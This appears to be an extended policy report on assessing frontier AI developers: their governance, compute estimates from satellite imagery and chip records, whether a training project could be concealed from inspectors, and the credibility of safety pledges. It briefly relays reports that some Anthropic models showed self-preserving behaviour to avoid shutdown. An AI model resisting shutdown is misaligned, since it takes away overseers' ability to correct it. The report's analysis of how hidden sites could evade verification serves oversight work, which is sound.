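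If New York applied its five-percent ownership rule to a private company with Anthropic's structure, a list based on the number of shares would include Amazon and Google, whose stakes are worth more than $100 billion each. It would leave out all seven founders and the Trust. Yet Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold non-voting stock, so a register of AI developers should record who can elect directors as well as who owns shares.

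The Trust has a majority on the board, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees, who get a special class of voting stock, side with them. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the founders can lose this power if fewer than three of them remain in their joint company for 90 days in a row. A 450-day transition then begins, after which their special share and the employees' stock disappear. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on, but thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

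The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself and must work through the directors it elects, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. Its power to elect a majority of the board is a safeguard against insiders' influence, but it also means that Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, as The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports, so an insider now has influence over the board.

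Suppliers have a different kind of power over Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, and up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceX. SpaceX is also a competitor, because it now owns the developer formerly known as xAI. To judge how much power the deal gives SpaceX, a regulator would need to know how quickly either side can end the contract and whether Anthropic could find a replacement.

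### How far to trust a prospectus

Anthropic amended its filing on 2 November, and its shares began trading on the 19th. OpenAI has not published an equivalent filing. It submitted a confidential draft in June (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the offering to 2027, calling this an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). In November its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought the company would be ready to go public in 2027 (Perez, 2026, *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*).

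A prospectus deserves more trust than a company blog post on votes and contracts, because investors who lose money can sue over false statements in it. However, the regulator does not vouch for the accuracy of a prospectus, as the first page of Anthropic's filing makes clear.

The risk warnings are harder to use as evidence. Lawyers tend to list every danger they can think of, since it is difficult to sue a company over a risk it disclosed. Anthropic's list runs to about 94 pages. We would expect any careful AI company to include a general warning that its models may act in harmful ways, whether or not it had seen worrying behaviour.

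More specific admissions are more useful. IBTimes Australia relays reports that some of Anthropic's models have shown "self-preserving" behaviour to avoid being shut down, and that the damage from a catastrophic incident could be too large for Anthropic to insure. The second admission matters for policy because lawsuits can only make developers pay for a disaster if they have the money, and Anthropic itself doubts that insurance would provide it for the largest disasters.

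Readers disagreed about how frank the filing was. Hindustan Times considered it one of the wildest prospectuses of the decade because it mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was downplaying both the danger and what it would sacrifice for safety. Both reactions make sense, because few prospectuses discuss human extinction, but Anthropic's leaders have often been blunter about it elsewhere. It is useful to compare what a company tells investors with what it tells everyone else.

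### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and has no outside shareholders and no trust or nonprofit above it. Alphabet's management can therefore overrule DeepMind's on a release or a training run. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each, so if they agree, the other shareholders cannot outvote them.

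After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would limit Google's control over their most powerful technology. The talks ended in 2021 without an agreement. An official who had read only DeepMind's statements about its independence could easily have asked the wrong people for a commitment.

Alphabet went public long before Anthropic, but its filings contain less information about its AI developer, Google DeepMind, than Anthropic's contain about Anthropic. A company must disclose what matters to its investors, and a decision that would transform Anthropic may be a small item in Alphabet's accounts. Alphabet's annual reports combine the cost of developing its general AI models with other expenses. DeepMind's British subsidiary files separate accounts in London, which have useful information about pay but cover only part of the group.

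Another company's documents sometimes contain information missing from a developer's own. Anthropic's prospectus shows that SpaceX's AI business expects about $3.1 billion a month from a single customer once all the promised computing capacity is running. Anyone studying a developer inside a larger company should also read its customers' and suppliers' filings.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund co-founded by Liang Wenfeng, who runs both. Reporters who examined Chinese company records in early 2025 put his stake in DeepSeek at about 84%, much of it held through other companies. That is enough to show who controls DeepSeek on paper, and it may be enough to apply New York's revenue test, which would add High-Flyer's income to DeepSeek's if Liang controls both.

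It is much harder to find out whether the Chinese state could stop a DeepSeek training run, or has ever tried to. Chinese law requires companies to accommodate Communist Party organisations and cooperate with intelligence work, but these requirements apply to every company, so we can learn little from them about DeepSeek in particular. DeepSeek has published no prospectus and no counterpart to OpenAI's agreement with a regulator, and its staff rarely criticise it in public. It does publish model weights and detailed technical papers, so foreigners know far more about its models than about its decisions.

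Some Chinese developers are easier to study. Zhipu, a rival in Beijing, had to publish a prospectus before it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. What outsiders learn about a company can depend as much on where it raises money as on where its offices are.

### OpenAI's board crisis

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Formally, the directors were in a strong position. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, investors had no vote, and OpenAI had warned investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board.

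Altman returned to OpenAI within five days of his dismissal. Microsoft had offered jobs to him and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, as the documents showed, and no court reversed their decision. But someone who had read only the charter would have expected the dismissal to last. To predict his return, they would also have needed to know that the staff were about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, that OpenAI depended on Microsoft's data centres, and that Microsoft had extensive rights to OpenAI's technology. The press had reported all of this before the dismissal.

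Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence of it "ever imposing its values on the for-profit". He is a little too harsh. The board did try once. Its formal power got the directors much less than they wanted, but Altman initially returned without a board seat and accepted an outside investigation. We also can't tell from one crisis what would have happened if the directors had explained themselves better or prepared the staff.

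Part of the OpenAI board's explanation for firing Sam Altman in November 2023 emerged only through a lawsuit. In October 2025 Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who voted to fire him, testified in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He said much of the material came from one colleague. The testimony is good evidence of why Sutskever voted to fire Altman, but weaker evidence that the accusations were true. It also came nearly two years after the vote, which is too late for an official who has to respond during a crisis.

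Audacy traces OpenAI's later restructuring to this episode. If the same dispute broke out today, the directors would have a clearer duty to put safety first, and two attorneys general would be watching. The directors would also have more to lose, because a mass resignation could destroy much of the value of the Foundation's stake. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in March 2026, so even if that stake had shrunk to a fifth of the company, it would have been worth about $170 billion.

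OpenAI's staff overruled the board by threatening to leave. If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, Anthropic's staff could instead overrule the Trust by voting with the founders. That would be more orderly, but the Trust would be least able to act in the kind of dispute that OpenAI's directors lost.

### What staff can tell outsiders

The letter from OpenAI's employees was excellent evidence of what they would do but poor evidence of whether Altman had misled the board, because most signatories couldn't have known and many had money at stake. Sutskever signed it three days after voting to dismiss Altman.

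Silence can be just as hard to interpret. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Outsiders who noticed how few former employees complained might have concluded that most were content. OpenAI dropped the terms after a journalist exposed them, but anyone using older departures as evidence should allow for their effect. (Legal protection for whistleblowers is a separate matter.)

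The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a right to warn the public about the dangers of AI. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. There were very few signers compared with the two companies' staff, but the anonymity suggests that people inside OpenAI thought speaking openly would hurt them.

Anyone using *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter of July 2026, as evidence should break down its signatures in the same way. The total matters less than how many of the signatories still work at a leading developer, what share of their colleagues they represent, and whether their employer objected. A hundred signatures from people who could lose their jobs would mean more than a thousand from people who had already left, and a letter that management supports is little evidence of dissent.

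People who resign in protest are unrepresentative of a project's staff. They are probably more worried than those who stay, and some later work for a rival or a campaign. According to NPR, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was not on a path to develop AI safely. They gave up good jobs, which suggests they were sincere. But they then built OpenAI's largest competitor, so their later criticisms of OpenAI need more checking than their first.

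The most useful staff statements contain something an outsider can verify, such as a date, a document or the result of a vote. A former employee's opinion that a company has become reckless might justify an inspection, but not a penalty without other evidence.

Anthropic's employees now have an unusually strong reason to be careful about what they say. The Tech Portal reports that most existing holders must wait up to 180 days after the listing to sell all their shares, though employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of theirs from the first day. Until about the middle of May 2027, a public warning that lowered the share price could cost the employee who made it a great deal of money. An absence of public warnings over the winter would therefore be weak evidence that staff have nothing to worry about, and a detailed warning from someone still holding shares would deserve prompt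 attention.

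## Estimating computing power, money and staff from outside

A company can't easily hide a large data centre, whatever its employees choose to tell outsiders. Building one takes land, a power supply, local government permits and hundreds of thousands of chips that only a few firms can make, so people outside the company hold records of it. This makes resources the most observable part of a project. The evidence is also hard to fake, because a company that wasn't serious could announce an enormous data centre but would be unlikely to install the cooling for one.

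Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, publishes the most detailed open estimates. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that the public had little idea of the true capacity of large data centers before Epoch AI started its database of them.

### From photographs to megawatts

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the researchers find a data centre and work out its size. They usually start with a news story, a company announcement or a social media post, then look for the site in satellite images. When they read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched the county for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings there with an Amazon site in Indiana. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data centre has cooling equipment outside or on the roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby.

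The cooling equipment also shows how big the operation is. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling system must be able to remove heat about as fast as the chips draw power. Epoch AI's model uses the specifications of hundreds of products to predict a cooling unit's capacity from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. For one Google building in Omaha, which has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, the model predicts a capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit for the building states how much water the towers can handle, which implies almost exactly the same capacity.

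The model can be badly wrong if someone misidentifies the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which they recognised as unrealistic for a building of that size. Standard Amazon buildings pose a different problem because they have no obvious fans outside, even though one building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

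Permits help with both problems. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so companies usually need a permit that lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. But the largest sites increasingly have too little backup to run at full power, and companies change the plans described in their permits, so it is best to use several sources. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had estimates from six sources, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.

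Epoch AI reckons that 80% of its estimates of IT power, the capacity available to the computing hardware, are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Total facility power, which includes cooling and other losses, is typically 20% to 40% higher at peak, and news reports often give a figure without specifying which of the two it is.

Outsiders can check some of this work. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* logs every major revision, such as a cut in November from 184 to 170 MW for Huawei's Horinger site. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to read the images. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells companies the results of a rival model that it doesn't publish, so its disagreements with Epoch AI are hard to settle. For example, *Data Centers 2026*, from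 the industry newsletter Data Center Richness, reports that Epoch AI had Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the first to reach a gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. A government that plans to rely on either ranking should probably pay for both.

### Following the chips

Analysts can also estimate computing power from chip sales. Nvidia, the largest seller, reports its revenue every quarter, and dividing its revenue from AI chips by an average price gives a rough number of chips sold. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* used Nvidia's revenue and the US share of the world's AI compute to estimate how much hardware an American national project could assemble.

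Announcements and accounts help show who bought the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming owners. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners.

Ownership estimates also supplement the satellite method, since satellite images don't show which chips a building contains. When Epoch AI has no better information, it assumes that a company installs chips about three months after buying them, and infers the chip type from what the company was buying at the time.

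But chips can change hands after the sale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. (An H100-equivalent is as much computing power as one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022.) The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. A count based on sales could therefore get the world total right but assign many chips to the wrong country.

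### A worked example

Colossus 2 is a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceX's AI business (formerly xAI). Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates the site's IT power at 946 MW. Four steps give a rough estimate of how large a model the site could train.

1. **Chips.** Epoch AI quotes SpaceX's own share-offering document, which describes the latest expansion as at least 220,000 chips and over 400 MW, or about 1.8 kilowatts (kW) per chip. Dividing 946 MW by 1.8 kW gives about 526,000 chips.
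2. **Peak speed.** The site uses Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips. By Nvidia's specifications, each can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so all of them together can do 1.3 × 10^21.
3. **Utilisation.** Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. Meta reported that its chips achieved 38% to 43% of their peak speed while training its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. A slightly more cautious 35% gives 4.6 × 10^20 operations per second.
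4. **Time.** A run of 100 days, the length that Epoch AI assumed for its national project, lasts 8.64 million seconds. Multiplying by that gives about 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

The first step can be improved by using the chip numbers in SpaceX's document, which total at least 440,000 across all three phases of the site. That is 2.15 kW of IT power per chip. It is higher than the 1.8 kW figure because that figure covers only the servers, while IT power includes about 14% more for other equipment, and because the earlier phases used more power per chip. With 440,000 chips, the total falls to 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

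The 946 MW estimate also comes from the chip numbers. SpaceX's figures for the three phases add up to 830 MW of server power, and adding 14% gives 946 MW. Epoch AI then checked this against satellite images, which showed enough cooling for about 850 MW and enough power generation for about 900 MW. So the estimate relies mainly on the company's own statement, and the satellite images support it. If a site's owner published nothing, the estimate would have to start from the cooling fans visible in the images.

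The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Input | Value used | Alternative | Result (10^27 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site power, if known only to within a factor of 1.4 | 946 MW | 676 or 1,324 MW | 2.4 or 4.7 |
| Power per chip | 2.15 kW | 1.8 kW | 4.0 |
| Operations per second per chip | 2.5 × 10^15 | 5 × 10^15 | 6.7 |
| Utilisation | 35% | 25% or 45% | 2.4 or 4.3 |
| Length of run | 100 days | 60 or 180 days | 2.0 or 6.0 |

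The higher chip speed applies to 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but quicker to process. Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use them, so the true figure may be closer to 6.7 than 3.3, although chips usually reach a smaller share of their peak speed with 8-bit numbers.

If the chip count is right, the estimate ranges from 1.4 × 10^27, with low values for speed, utilisation and time, to 15 × 10^27, with high values for all three. This elevenfold range is far too wide to show which of two similar developers is ahead, but it is enough to judge whether the site could pass a legal threshold of 10^26. On the central figures, the whole site would pass that threshold in about three days.

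### What the chips were doing

The calculation assumes that the whole site works on a single training run, which is unlikely. Epoch AI lists three users of Colossus 2: Anthropic, SpaceX's own AI business, and Cursor, which makes programming tools. Satellite images cannot show how they divide the site's computing power. Epoch AI also lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which SpaceX owns, so ranking developers by the data centres they own would credit at least part of each site to the wrong company. A training run can also use more than one site. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centres.

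Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says that its figures are for capacity, and a site may not always run at capacity. Even a company with a full site to itself would use the chips for final training runs, experiments that never become products, and serving customers.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that outsiders try to estimate this split from public sources, and cites a 2025 attempt by Josh You of Epoch AI. He estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to serving users. The final training runs of the models it released cost well under $1 billion, and most of the research money went to experiments and unreleased models.

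If the users of Colossus 2 divided their computing in the same way, less than a seventh of it would go to final training runs, or under 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. This is only a rough illustration, since You's figures came largely from press reports about OpenAI's finances and the proportions have probably changed since 2024. But the correction is about as large as most of the others combined, and nobody can make it by looking at the site.

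More computing power doesn't necessarily mean a larger training run. OpenAI's supply of chips was growing quickly when it released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August, but Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found that it could improve a model more cheaply by giving it extra training in reasoning after the main run, so it could start from a smaller model and finish sooner. The prices also suggest that GPT-5 is the smaller model, since OpenAI charged developers $75 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input to GPT-4.5 and $1.25 for GPT-5. Epoch AI's conclusion remains uncertain because OpenAI never published the training compute for these models.

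An official who had followed only OpenAI's data centres in 2025 would have expected GPT-5's training run to be larger than its predecessor's, but it was smaller. It would also have been wrong to conclude from the smaller run that OpenAI was slowing down, because GPT-5 was the better model.

### Run rates, leaks and audited accounts

Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs about $38 billion to build per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for buildings, land and utilities. At that rate, Colossus 2 would cost $35.8 billion to build. This can be very different from what any company spent on the site last year, because SpaceX may have borrowed the money and Anthropic pays rent.

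Revenue figures look more precise than these estimates but often mean less than they seem to. One commentator's figure of $81 billion a year for Anthropic, for example, is a run rate, which a company usually calculates by multiplying a recent month's revenue by twelve. It therefore implies revenue of about $6.75 billion in that month, not $81 billion over the past year. If monthly revenue had climbed steadily from $0.75 billion to $6.75 billion over the year, the total would have been about $45 billion.

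A company can also base its run rate on an unusually good month. If it sells through a cloud provider, it can count either the full price that customers pay or only its own share, so two companies with the same sales can publish different run rates.

Audited accounts are more reliable than a run rate, because an outside accountant has tested the figures against the company's records and the company must say how it counts revenue. Anthropic had to include audited accounts in its prospectus, but the last full year they could cover was 2025, when the company was much smaller. Any later figures there are normally unaudited. A regulator should use the audited accounts to check whether a company has passed a legal revenue threshold. The run rate is more useful for judging what Anthropic can afford next year.

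OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so many of the figures in circulation come from unnamed people talking to journalists. The source may be an investor reading from the accounts or an employee who wants the share price to rise, and readers can't tell which. A second newspaper's report adds a good deal if it has its own source, but nothing if it repeats the first newspaper's figure. It also helps if the journalist identifies the kind of document the figure came from. If the journalist doesn't, a policymaker should use the figure only for decisions that would be the same if it were wrong by a third.

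### Counting people

Chan, Padarath and colleagues think outsiders can also estimate researcher headcount. The usual method is to count the people whose LinkedIn profiles name the company as their employer, then correct for staff without profiles and for leavers who haven't updated theirs. The correction is easier if the true number is available for a similar company. British companies of any size must state their average number of employees in their accounts, so DeepMind's subsidiary can serve as a check. If it reported 2,000 employees and a search found 1,600 profiles, the searcher could raise the counts for other companies by a quarter.

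Counting researchers separately is harder. OpenAI and Anthropic give many of their researchers and engineers the same job title, "member of technical staff", partly because the work overlaps.

Job advertisements are better evidence of where a company is trying to grow than of how many people it is hiring. An advertisement for technicians in a small town can reveal a data centre, and several for chip designers suggest that a developer wants to rely less on Nvidia. But one advertisement may cover twenty jobs, or none if the company has left an old one up.

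Headcount is also becoming a worse measure of how much research a company can do, because AI systems now do part of the work. A developer may greatly increase its research over a year without adding staff.

### Could anyone hide a project?

Most of these methods assume that the company isn't trying to hide. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI compute as of early December 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Presumably very little of the rest is secret, and most of it may be in smaller sites that nobody has written about.

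Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a site would have to be to escape detection. They think a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents is still mostly detectable, because it draws about 10 MW and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 could use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 would fit in a 12-metre container with an ordinary air-conditioning unit.

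Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10 MW limit on one study, in which a program searched satellite images for data centres. It found every one above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and they acknowledge that the study can't establish the smallest site a determined intelligence agency could find.

A site would be harder to find if a government tried to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could fully rule out a concealed site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger one would be difficult to hide. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce power on that scale, so a state might be able to run such a site off the grid. If a hidden site did use the grid, its steady demand day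 and night might reveal it, but cryptocurrency mines have the same pattern, and the US has at least 137 of them.

With the same assumptions as for Colossus 2, 100,000 H100s could do about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. That is about a tenth of what Colossus 2 could do, but still a frontier-scale run by New York's definition. A site with 10,000 H100s could do about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The amount of computing that can be hidden is also growing, since Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year.

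Chip records might set an upper limit on how many chips a project could hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace most of the chips without a known owner, leaving about a million unaccounted for, and they treat this as a rough maximum for the largest hidden cluster. But that assumes the known owners still have their chips. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate suggests that hundreds of thousands of those chips may now be elsewhere, so the maximum could be too low.

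The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made a more ambitious estimate for *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the US and China agree to put their AI chips under joint inspection. The estimate assumes that China competently diverts chips starting a year before the agreement, and that the US competently carries out the plan's policies. A passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* gives an 80% chance that China could get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the US unambiguous evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, reports the result as being able to track down 98.5% of existing chips. The post says that most chips are in sites too big to hide and that sales records could locate the rest.

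World compute in the scenario is so large that even these percentages give a secret project 1.5 million H100-equivalents in the middle estimate, more than Colossus 2 has today. One commenter objected that this might be enough to build a superintelligence. Someone replied that the agreement would let the monitored projects use far more compute, so a secret one could copy their algorithms but not their scale. The scenario's team says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. The estimate also depends on an agreement that doesn't exist. Without one, no American inspector can visit a suspicious building in China, and sales records are much less useful if nobody can check where the chips are now.

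A secret project's staff may be harder to hide than its chips. Scher and Thiergart list spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews among the ways to detect such a project, and consider them highly feasible. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. An observer today could look for well-known AI researchers who stop publishing or disappear from their employers' websites. Missing publications would be a weaker sign than in 1942, because leading AI companies already keep much of their research private. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that smaller sites employ fewer people and so leave fewer traces.

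An undeclared project could, however, run inside a declared building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining satellite images and open sources with inspections of suspect sites, and checking that declared data centres have no hidden rooms full of chips. But a company with legitimate access to a large site wouldn't need a hidden room. It could start an undeclared training run on chips that had been serving customers the day before, and the cooling fans on the roof would look the same.

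## Judging stated goals, plans and safety pledges

Observers cannot tell from a data centre's roof what its users intend to train there next year, so they depend largely on what companies announce. Some announcements reveal much more than others.

A mission statement mainly shows how a company wants recruits, customers and officials to see it. It matters more if somebody can enforce it, as two state attorneys general can with parts of OpenAI's. A technical target with a date is good evidence of what the researchers are working on, but weaker evidence that they will finish on time, because an ambitious date helps attract staff and investors. A spending plan shows how much computing power the managers expect to need and think somebody will pay for. A safety pledge shows which dangers a company acknowledges and gives outsiders a standard to hold it to. How well the pledge predicts behaviour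 depends mostly on what the company would lose by breaking it.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can hold them to it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), for example, reports "strong progress toward creating an automated AI researcher by March of 2028". OpenAI would probably have written the same if progress had been mediocre, and no outsider could have disproved it. Cheap talk can still be informative when speaker and listener want the same thing. A developer that warns a government about hackers trying to steal its models usually wants the government to understand the threat correctly.

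A costly signal is an action that an insincere company would find too expensive to copy. Suppose a developer can earn a reputation for safety, worth $50 million to it, by passing an outside audit. If passing would cost a careful company $20 million and a careless one $100 million, because the careless one has more to fix, only the careful company will do it. If passing would cost each of them $20 million, both will do it, and a regulator can't use the audit to tell them apart, even though it was expensive.

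Anthropic sent a costly signal in February 2026, when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government told its agencies to stop using Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* counts the dispute among several decisions that cost Anthropic a lot. Outsiders don't have to rely on Anthropic's account, because the government publicly announced its own side. The refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic would give up government business to keep those two restrictions, but it is little evidence of how carefully the company trains its models. The refusal also won Anthropic new customers, so the net cost may have been smaller than it looked.

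The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways states make threats believable, which he called sinking costs and tying hands. An AI developer sinks costs when it spends money in advance, for example on a security team. It ties its hands when it arranges to lose something later if it breaks its word. Most safety pledges are attempts to tie hands, but usually the developer risks only its reputation.

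### Five questions to ask

An official can judge most statements by asking five questions.

1. Is it specific enough that the company's friends and critics would agree on whether it had kept its word?
2. Does it have a date?
3. Has the company set aside money, chips or staff for it?
4. Could an outsider check the result?
5. What would the company lose by breaking it?

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured so far to aligning superintelligent AI (making it do what people intend). The pledge did not cover compute acquired later, so if OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total. OpenAI published no budget, outsiders could not see how it divided its chips, and breaking the pledge carried no penalty.

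Both leaders of the team that was to receive the compute left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had been struggling to get enough compute. Press reports, citing unnamed people, said it had never come close to getting 20%. The four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still keep its promise, but nobody outside the company would know.

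Adding up the answers to the five questions would be a mistake, because a precise, dated promise that nobody can check deserves little more trust than a vague one.

| Statement | Outcome by December 2026 | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025: an automated research intern by September 2026 | Declared met in September 2026 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, October 2025: an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Not yet due; "strong progress" | OpenAI |
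| OpenAI, 2025: $500 billion for data centres over four years, later about $1.4 trillion over eight | About $600 billion by 2030, in plans given to investors in February 2026 | The press |
| OpenAI, July 2023: 20% of the compute secured so far for alignment, over four years | Team dissolved in 2024, reportedly without getting near 20% | Former staff and the press |
| Anthropic, September 2023: pause training if safeguards fall behind | Withdrawn in February 2026 | Anyone who compares the published policies |
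| Anthropic, September 2023: test models every three months | Three days late in 2024, after which the interval became six months | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, February 2026: outdo outsiders at finding holes in its safeguards by January 2027 | Declared complete in October 2026 | Anthropic |
| Twenty companies, from May 2024: publish a safety framework | 12 had done so by November 2025 | Outside researchers |

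In four of the eight rows, the company that made the statement is the only judge.

### Research targets and spending plans

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced the two research targets in October 2025. The Information reported that the nearer target was AI that could do research at the level of a research intern. That wording does not specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached this target "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

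OpenAI also reported that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This helps sceptics but doesn't refute the claim, since human interns need help too. However, a stricter definition could have reversed the verdict.

The 2028 target has the same weakness. In *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, Harvey (2025) took it to mean an AI that could carry out entire research projects autonomously. OpenAI now describes a researcher that "can work under human supervision", a standard a system might meet much sooner. An official who wants to use the target should ask OpenAI now which tasks, what success rate and how much help would count as meeting it, and publish the answer.

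OpenAI's spending plans have moved in both directions. In January 2025 it and its partners announced $500 billion for American data centres over four years. By November Altman described commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, but in February 2026 OpenAI was reportedly telling investors to expect it to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. The last two figures cover different periods, so comparing them directly, which gives a cut of more than half, is misleading. Spread evenly, $1.4 trillion over eight years is $875 billion over five, so the cut may be nearer a third. It would be smaller still if OpenAI had always meant to spend most of the money in the later years.

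Some of these plans rested on non-binding agreements. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and five months later it invested $30 billion instead. Anthropic's commitment to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon is better evidence, because Anthropic disclosed it in a prospectus. An official estimating future electricity demand should count signed contracts and sites under construction, and treat anything else as an ambition.

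Anthropic also sets dated goals for its safety work. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal of finding weaknesses in the company's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic declared the goal met after comparing its automated system's findings with those outsiders' work between April and September. This goal is better than the intern target because it specified a comparison in advance, but Anthropic also wrote the report used to decide whether the goal was met.

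### The pledge to pause

When Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it was the first company with a safety framework of this kind. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic said the policy implicitly required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had an escape clause in a footnote. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version extended this to cases where any competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still thought the pledge was binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

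Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic's main argument in the policy is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that it had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that one company might be unable to meet the highest security standards alone.

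Anthropic's reasons don't show whether it was sincere, because a company that only wanted to avoid an expensive pause could have given the same ones. The reasons may still be correct, and Williams and Freund largely accept them. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that the company wouldn't keep. They also worry that other developers will copy the retreat without the detailed risk reports that Anthropic introduced at the same time.

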